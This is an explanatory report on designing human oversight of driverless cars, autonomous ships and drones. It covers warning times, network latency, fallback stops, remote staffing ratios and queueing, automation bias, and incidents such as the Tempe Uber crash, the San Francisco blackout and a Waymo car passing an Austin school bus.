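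People need more time to understand a situation than to react to it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study found that drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning. These results come from separate experiments and aren't directly comparable, but a designer who measured only reaction time would have chosen the three-second warning.

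Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over the car, but Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers with that much time still had a poor grasp of the situation. They propose that the warning time equal the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre. In the examples they collected, the recommended warning times left an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers used different tests of success.

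*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* turns this idea into a check that a car can make while driving. The software subtracts a safety margin from the distance to the hazard and divides by the car's speed to get the time available. It then compares this with the total time the driver needs to react, reach the controls and steady the car. With a hazard 150 metres away and a 10-metre margin, the driver has about 9 seconds at 35 mph but only 4.5 at 70 mph. If a driver needs 7 seconds, a handover is feasible only at the lower speed. When there isn't enough time, the software strengthens the warning and starts to brake, hold the lane or avoid the collision.

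A remote worker can click "approve" as reflexively as a driver reaches for the wheel. A company that records only how fast its staff respond may reward them for answering before they have understood the question. To check their understanding, it could replay recorded scenes, pause each one at the moment of the answer, and ask the worker to describe what is moving and where.

### Latency and the 300-millisecond warning

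The companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey in 2026 gave very different one-way latency figures, which his office compiled.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | Not published |
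| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Waymo argues that the route through the network affects latency much more than physical distance does, noting that its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The Senator's office replies that latency for Waymo's staff in the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Both are right, but the difference adds only 0.2 seconds to a round trip, or about 3 metres at 35 mph. Waymo's figures are also medians, so half of all messages take longer, by an amount the figures don't show.

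The office's report warns that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, based on a simulator experiment that Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019. According to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), people drove remotely with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. A delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference, but 300 clearly worsened driving in difficult tasks such as steering between pylons. In simpler or slower tasks, drivers could often tolerate 300. Neumeier's 2019 talk, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, set a maximum of 250 milliseconds but listed 300 as tolerable. The evidence suggests that driving gets worse as the delay grows, with no sharp boundary at 300.

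A latency figure can leave out much of the delay a driver experiences. In the newer experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 25 participants drove a simulated car with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay. But the equipment already took about 413 milliseconds to show a driver the result of turning the wheel, so the total delays were roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds. With good video, people drove at practically the same speed with 300 milliseconds added as with none. The researchers could not show this for poor video. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 milliseconds added as with 100, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such delays are safe, and speed alone would have been a poor measure of safety.

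The 300-millisecond figure does not apply directly to advice. A remote driver steers, watches the result and corrects it many times a minute. Because of the delay, each correction responds to a position the car has already left, so the driver may steer too far and have to correct again. An adviser sends one message while the vehicle continues to steer itself, so the delay occurs only once in each direction. If the adviser needs five seconds to think, a half-second round trip makes the exchange only 10% longer.

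Advice can still go out of date. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second, and the latency is again 250 milliseconds each way. If the worker studies a still image for five seconds, the cyclist has moved more than 27 metres by the time the answer reaches the car. With live video, the last image the worker saw is half a second old when the answer arrives, and the cyclist has moved 2.5 metres. The designer should therefore limit the age of the information on which the advice is based. The Senator's office found no research or federal standard that sets a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

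### When nobody answers

When an answer is late or never comes, a driverless car should enter its minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The trigger can be a missed deadline for the answer, a connection that fails or becomes too slow, a broken component, or the car leaving the conditions it can handle. Motional's car makes a controlled stop if it loses the connection while someone is helping it. Waymo's can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, which may be safer than stopping at once in a tunnel or on a bend.

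The fallback must work without the person whose absence triggered it. The Senator's office notes that the companies' plans assume the car can pull off the road without guidance. That assumption could fail if the car requested help after misreading the road, because it may have to choose a stopping place using the same faulty perception. A designer can test for this by cutting the connection when the car is already misreading the road, as well as during ordinary driving.

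"Minimal" risk means the lowest risk among the car's remaining options, which may still be high if the car stops in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues point out that a car in a minimal risk condition cannot resume its journey without outside help. While the car waits, a stop that was safe for the first ten seconds may become harmful after two minutes.

In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that the car was picking up a passenger nearby and got stuck sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn. A bystander's video shows the ambulance behind it and people shouting at the car to move.

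A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. The officer took about another 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police reported no serious consequences.

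By the usual measure, time to collision, this car had enough time because it was hardly moving and was not about to hit anything. But it could delay treatment for someone with a gunshot wound, and a patient who is bleeding heavily may not survive a three-minute delay. Waymo's remote staff were in contact with the officer, but a person at the scene had to clear the road. A lawyer or engineer judging such a system should therefore ask both how quickly a car can stop and how long a stopped car takes to get out of the way.

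The case also shows that designers need to set a time limit for the stop. If a car is blocking a lane when it detects a siren, it could abandon its planned manoeuvre and move just far enough to open a gap, without waiting for advice. If it cannot do that safely, responders need a quick way to take control. In Austin, switching the car to manual and driving it away took longer than any other step, so a faster handover to the officer might have saved more time than a faster connection to Waymo.

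### Buying time

Slowing down gives the person more time. A car that slows from 35 to 20 mph before it requests help needs 62 metres to stop on a person's advice, instead of 118. If it is still going 35 mph when it sends the request but immediately starts braking gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 77 metres. On a fast road, though, a car that slows down for every shape it is unsure about endangers the traffic behind it.

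An earlier request also helps, but some cars make requests far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles that drifted out of their lane. One alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. With an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a driver who relied on the alert would have had almost no chance of keeping the car in its lane.

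A request can come too early. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They also cite a study in which seven seconds' notice was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. When cars ask remote staff for help early, they send more requests, many of them about problems the car would have solved alone, which can lengthen the queue for help.

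A vehicle can also make a cautious holding manoeuvre, a small movement that keeps it safe until somebody takes over. Ships need this more than cars do, because they cannot always stop, stopping can add to the danger, and their operators take longer to respond. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite an experiment on inland vessels in which takeovers could take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. A survey about merchant ships suggests that takeovers take several minutes, including the walk to the controls.

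Christensen and colleagues studied the interval between an alert and the operator's override. The draft international code for autonomous ships requires a vessel in trouble to notify the operator, enter a fallback state planned in advance and accept an override at any time. It must not change the voyage plan without approval. Within these rules, the researchers built a system that works as follows:

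1. An alert freezes one image from the vessel's forward camera.
2. Software marks the water and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of obstacles.
3. An AI model that can interpret images picks one path, or chooses to hold position.
4. The vessel follows the path at one knot, about half a metre per second.
5. The operator can take over by joystick. The vessel responds to the joystick at once, while the software's influence fades out.

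If the model fails or returns an unusable answer, the vessel holds its position. The model can choose only among paths the software has already checked, so the worst mistake it can make is to move the vessel slowly over what looks like open water.

The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes showing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, using three votes per scene, chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always turning as far to starboard as possible. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap. The models did worst with small, distant cues such as the diver's flag, where a wrong path could take the vessel over a diver nobody can see.

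In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen path left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping its course brought it 4.3 metres closer. But after ten seconds, the chosen path had also brought it slightly closer. The manoeuvre therefore gave the operator some extra time to act only if they took a while to arrive.

The system then ran five times on a real vessel near a diver's flag, with researchers triggering the alert by hand. Each time the operator took control and brought the vessel safely to the dock. But the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator might already have taken over within 20. Faster models took six or seven seconds on the test scenes and scored only slightly lower. A holding manoeuvre needs its own time limit, and the vessel should do something simple and safe, such as slowing down, while the software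 chooses.

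## Working out how many vehicles one person can oversee

A remote worker may be able to answer a car in five seconds, but the car has to wait if the worker is busy with another car for the next two minutes. This wait adds to the other delays between vehicle and person. Its length depends on how many vehicles each person oversees, how often those vehicles need help, and whether they need it at the same time.

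### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use *fan-out* to mean the number of machines one person can operate at once. The usual estimate is

**fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Suppose a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes the person can give one minute each to nine other drones, so the fan-out, the number of drones one person can oversee, is 10.

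Olsen and Goodrich proposed the estimate in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) to help designers compare ways of controlling robots. They derived it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is a tenth in the drone example and nearly all for someone driving an ordinary car. They also warned that the two times can mislead. Slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but usually makes it less useful. Interaction time also grows as the person takes on more robots and has to remember what each one is doing.

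A year later, Olsen and Wood found in *Fan-out* that neglect time is hard to measure in advance. They placed simulated robots at random and timed how long each ran before it got stuck, but these times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short errands because they didn't trust them with long ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can run by itself from how long a person believes it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage.

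Even with accurate times, the estimate holds only if the vehicles need attention one at a time. The share of time a person is busy equals the number of vehicles divided by the fan-out, so a person whose vehicles equal the fan-out has no free time. For example, ten drones that each need one minute in ten keep a person busy all the time. If two need attention at once, one has to wait, and the person has no spare minute to catch up, so a safe number of vehicles has to be lower than the fan-out.

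Queueing theory shows how much lower. If requests reach one person at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait is

**handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)**

When requests take one minute to handle, the average wait is one minute if the person is busy half the time, four minutes at 80% and nine minutes at 90%.

### Experiments with several vehicles

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the fan-out estimate, dividing neglect time by the sum of interaction time and waiting time. They then tested 12 people, most with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions in two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

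Including the time drones spent waiting for attention cut the estimated number a person could manage by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, occurred because the person had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Queues caused only a small part. One version of the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds, and the estimate still fell by 36%. Another version recommended ways to spread out the work. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and in the harder session they could not effectively control all four. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

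A vehicle that requests help itself avoids much of this unnoticed waiting, except when it fails to detect its own error.

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, NASA, 2025) uses data from an experiment in which 12 licensed pilots handled the radio calls for either four or 12 simulated air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. With 12 aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. They often made errors such as using the wrong call sign or frequency, with both four aircraft and 12. In 1,117 recorded voice exchanges, pilots failed 27 times to read back the controller's instruction, a step that lets the controller catch a misunderstanding.

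Saephan and Sadler then used the measured call times in a queue model, with these results:

| Aircraft per pilot | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait before a call | Chance that a call need not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 72% |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 45% |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 32% |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 20% |

Tripling the number of aircraft made the average wait almost ten times as long. In one simulated half-hour with 12 aircraft, the pilot handled calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break. Earlier research found that people supervising several vehicles perform worse when they are busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time. By that standard, six to ten aircraft per pilot would be suitable. But the model covers only radio calls and allows no time for switching between aircraft, so a pilot with other duties could manage fewer.

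Evidence from ships supports the same conclusion. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 gamers and navigators supervise either one or three simulated vessels. Each participant dealt with one emergency that the automation detected and one that they had to detect themselves. Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds to act than with 60, and without decision-support software than with it. Half an hour of passive monitoring bored them more than five minutes did, but made little difference to their performance. Neither group did better overall.

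Christensen and colleagues write that they know of no published demonstration in which one operator supervised several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions. Most remote centres for ships still give each operator only one vessel. A shipping company that plans for one person to oversee three would therefore have to produce the evidence itself.

### A queue for 3,000 robotaxis

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The staff answer requests from the vehicles rather than watching them continuously, so whether this ratio is safe depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes.

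Waymo has not published either number, so this example assumes them. If a request takes 20 seconds, one person can handle 180 an hour, and 70 people can handle 12,600. Across 3,000 vehicles, that is 4.2 requests per vehicle per hour.

| Assumed requests per vehicle per hour | Total requests per hour | Share of staff time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 71% | Manageable |
| 4.2 | 12,600 | 100% | No spare time |
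| 6 | 18,000 | 143% | 5,400 more unanswered requests every hour |

At three requests per vehicle, waiting times depend heavily on whether the staff share the work. If each person had their own 43 cars, a request would wait about 50 seconds on average. If any free person can take any request, and requests arrive independently, only about one in 200 has to wait at all. A large shared team can therefore handle the usual cases where several requests happen to arrive at once.

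Sharing does not help when the whole fleet needs more help at once. After one hour at six requests per vehicle, 5,400 requests are waiting, and a car joining the queue waits nearly 26 minutes. If the rate then falls back to three an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 3,600 requests an hour and takes another hour and a half to clear.

The real margin could be larger or smaller. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are always off the road, which leaves more staff time for each of the others. But the 70 staff include a team that also deals with collisions and emergency services. Unusual scenes take longer to understand. If the average request took 40 seconds instead of 20, the limit would fall to 2.1 requests per vehicle per hour.

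### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

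Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for their answer. At a single broken light, the wait is usually short because staff reply promptly. During the blackout, many cars could need this confirmation at once.

For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning some to their depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

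California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless vehicle stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo's vehicles had 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, or almost two per vehicle. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, people had to retrieve the vehicle. Some of those vehicles were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two vehicles that emergency workers had moved.

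The total includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead, as well as those stopped by dark signals. Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The measure can also understate a problem, because a car that waits 115 seconds at each of five junctions adds nothing to the count, and a 40-minute stop counts the same as a two-minute one. Waymo did not break down the stops by length, so the 96% figure shows that most cars could move again, but not how long they had been in the way.

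Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so the cars there have more information and send fewer requests. Marking an area removes some human checks just when the streets are most disorderly. This is still reasonable if, as Waymo reports, the cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases, because each confirmation then prevented little harm and kept a car waiting at a junction. It would be a mistake if in the remaining cases the cars would have driven into crossing traffic.

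### Other mass stoppages

Another fleet stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that 80 to 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the city's main roads, and that several drivers ran into the back of them. It attributes this to a loss of communication with the company's cloud platform, after which each car entered its minimal risk condition and stopped where it was. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before police helped them out.

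In preliminary findings, police blamed a system fault and reported no injuries, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause by September. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. When the passenger pressed the emergency button, an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let them get out, but did not get the car moving.

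If the connection was at fault, more remote staff would not have helped. China's draft safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, requires the vehicle to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Robotaxi permits were suspended for several months after Wuhan. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that they were in force again, and Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August.

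San Francisco had two more stoppages that year. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so the company needed tow trucks. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes how Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

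A blackout, a lost connection, a crowd and a flood each affected many vehicles at once, and a staffing plan based on average demand does not allow for that. Extra remote staff could have shortened the queue during the blackout, but the cars in Wuhan needed a better way to act alone, and those with flat batteries needed people on the street.

### Official ratios

Global Times reports that guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety inspectors if the local authorities agree, and require at least one inspector for every three vehicles. The English translation, CSET's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the text as a trial version and notes that no final version had appeared online when CSET published the translation.

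At that ratio, 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 people on duty instead of Waymo's 70. But the jobs differ, because the Chinese guidelines provide for remote staff who monitor vehicles, while Waymo's staff answer questions. The drone experiment showed that someone who has to notice problems unprompted can cover far fewer vehicles.

A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, and it leaves spare staff for a surge. But it applies equally to a car that needs help twice a day and one that needs it every ten minutes, and it offers no protection if the connection fails. A regulator could instead require a company to answer a set share of requests within a time limit, and to prove it can do so on its worst days as well as its average ones. Aviation regulators already allow some variation between operators. By November 2024, according to Saephan and Sadler, five American companies were certified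 to deliver packages with teams of remote pilots managing larger numbers of drones.

### A procedure for staffing

The company first has to estimate the ordinary load from its own records, using the busiest hour instead of the daily average. Handling time should include the time a person takes to switch from the previous scene and understand the new one. If a fleet of 1,000 cars sends three requests per car in its busiest hour, and each takes 20 seconds, that is 60,000 seconds of work, enough to occupy 17 people completely. To keep them busy no more than 70% of the time, the company needs 24. It should repeat the estimate for every new city. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 American cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for.

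The company should next test surges in which many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose a blackout affects 400 of the 1,000 cars, and each of those sends a request every two minutes while the others send requests at their usual rate. The total rises from 3,000 requests an hour to 13,800, enough to keep 77 people busy without a pause. The 24 on duty would fall behind by almost 9,500 requests an hour. The company can run this test in simulation by replaying a real day with the traffic lights switched off, then repeat it with a flood, a large public event and the loss of one of its own operations centres. It should also test a network failure, which no number of staff can make up for.

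Few companies would pay 77 people to be on duty in case of a blackout, so the company has to decide in advance when to shrink its operations. Within the 70% limit, the 24 staff could serve the 600 unaffected cars and only about 40 of those in the blackout. The other 360 would have to leave the area, park or manage without confirmation. A rising request rate is a better trigger than reports of blocked junctions because it comes earlier. In San Francisco, the service was suspended about 55 minutes after requests surged. In the example with 3,000 vehicles and six requests per vehicle, each ten minutes of delay adds 900 unanswered requests. The trigger should be set low enough to give cars with passengers time to finish their trips. Either the software or a named person on duty should have the authority to act on it without further approval.

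The plan must also cover retrieval crews. If 60 cars need retrieving and each takes a crew 45 minutes, ten crews need four and a half hours.

Finally, the company has to decide what a car does while it waits. A car that will probably need confirmation at a junction should request it before arriving and wait where others can pass. Staff should answer requests from cars that are blocking a lane or an emergency vehicle before requests from safely parked cars, even if the parked cars sent theirs first. Every request needs a time limit, after which the car either proceeds under stricter rules, such as crossing slowly behind other traffic, or turns away and parks. The car should keep enough charge to get off the road after a long wait.

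## Designing checks that catch the machine's errors

A person can have the authority to stop a machine, enough time to do it and a manageable workload, and still miss its errors. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the automation is working and take over when it fails. The person also gets the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

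Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens, and that they lose skills they don't use. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the person cannot check each decision properly and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

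### Why people miss errors

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours. This loss of vigilance is clearest in dull tasks with faint signals. The ship experiment by Veitch and colleagues found little effect from half an hour of passive monitoring, so half an hour is a warning sign for designers, not a fixed limit.

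People monitor automation less well when they also have other tasks. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants caught only 33% of the engine faults it missed, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. People whose only job was to monitor the engines did well even when reliability was constant. The busier participants had apparently looked elsewhere because the automation performed steadily.

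People also make mistakes when they are looking at the right information. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students an automated aid for a simple flight simulation. They told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

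Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists were shown breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

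Rare faults are easier to miss than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If these rates held for a person checking 10,000 machine decisions, that person would miss 160 of 1,000 errors when a tenth of the decisions were wrong, and 30 of 100 when one in a hundred was wrong. The machine's errors would fall by a factor of ten, but the number missed would fall only by a factor of about five. The expected-harm rule therefore overestimates the benefit of human checks if a designer assumes the catch rate stays the same as the machine improves.

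Some skills fade more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they often had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. In medicine, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The pilots' results suggest that remote operators should practise interpreting unfamiliar scenes as well as using the controls.

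### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
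|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Kept changing its classification of her, and discarded her earlier movement each time |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her as if she were stationary |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back hard braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Alerted the safety driver and began a gradual slowdown |

The NTSB found that the software never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the software to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot* explains that the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

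The car was travelling at about 40 mph and was some 100 metres away when it first detected her. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needed 32 metres to stop. An attentive driver would have had up to 3.8 seconds to notice her and start braking, if they could see her that far away in the dark. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time, but immediate braking could have cut the impact speed from 40 mph to about 23 mph.

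The safety driver was looking down. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones until she called for help. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. Fatigue from a long watch is an unlikely explanation, because she had been driving for only about 19 minutes, which is shorter than the first half-hour of Mackworth's test.

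Uber had weakened the other protections. Its developers had disabled the self-driving system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically. They had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which Streetsblog USA says was incompatible with Uber's system. The company relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and drivers need much longer than that on average to take over.

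Less than five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The remaining person had to watch the road and handle the system's display. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed most faults when doing this kind of divided work. Uber recorded its drivers on video but rarely reviewed the recordings, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to counter their complacency as contributing causes.

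After the crash, Uber changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Braking that early would have helped more than a faster alert to a driver who had stopped watching the road.

### The school bus in Austin

Unlike the person in Tempe, who failed to notice a danger, a person in Austin, Texas, answered a direct question wrongly. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires.

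The car then sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus in all, four of them before the worker replied. Nobody was hurt. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

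The car correctly stopped, and it would have stayed within the law if it had waited until the bus withdrew its signals. It committed a violation because the worker wrongly told it that the signals were not active. Automation bias does not explain the worker's mistake well, because the car's question had suggested that the signals might be active.

Five weeks later, Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the car "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe". Other companies gave similar assurances. But the worker in Austin had supplied information about the bus, not a path. Like an answer about the colour of a traffic light, that information was harder for the car to check. Once the software accepted it, it would have treated passing the bus as lawful.

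The senator had also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo treated that information as confidential, and its letter does not mention the Austin incident. Motional said it had had no such events.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the worker held an American driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images, and why the car followed unsafe advice. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the bus was stopped and the delay to Waymo's American centres is typically a fraction of a second. The images may still have been unclear, or the worker may have misread them. As of September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and gave no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

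Waymo's software had made similar mistakes on its own. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says that some cars had stopped for school buses and then set off before the signals ended. Waymo had already updated the software in all the affected cars, but better software could not prevent a violation if the car accepted a wrong answer from a person.

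In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. The NTSB is also investigating another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

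Koopman notes that most of the early reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while in Atlanta somebody had to see a violation happen. A company that relies on its own cars and staff to find such errors may undercount them, because the cars and the staff both had to be mistaken for the error to occur.

### When people and AI do better together

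The Austin worker made the car's decision worse, but combining a person with a machine does not always have that result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

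The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone when people were better, but adding people reduced it by 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell better when to trust the machine.

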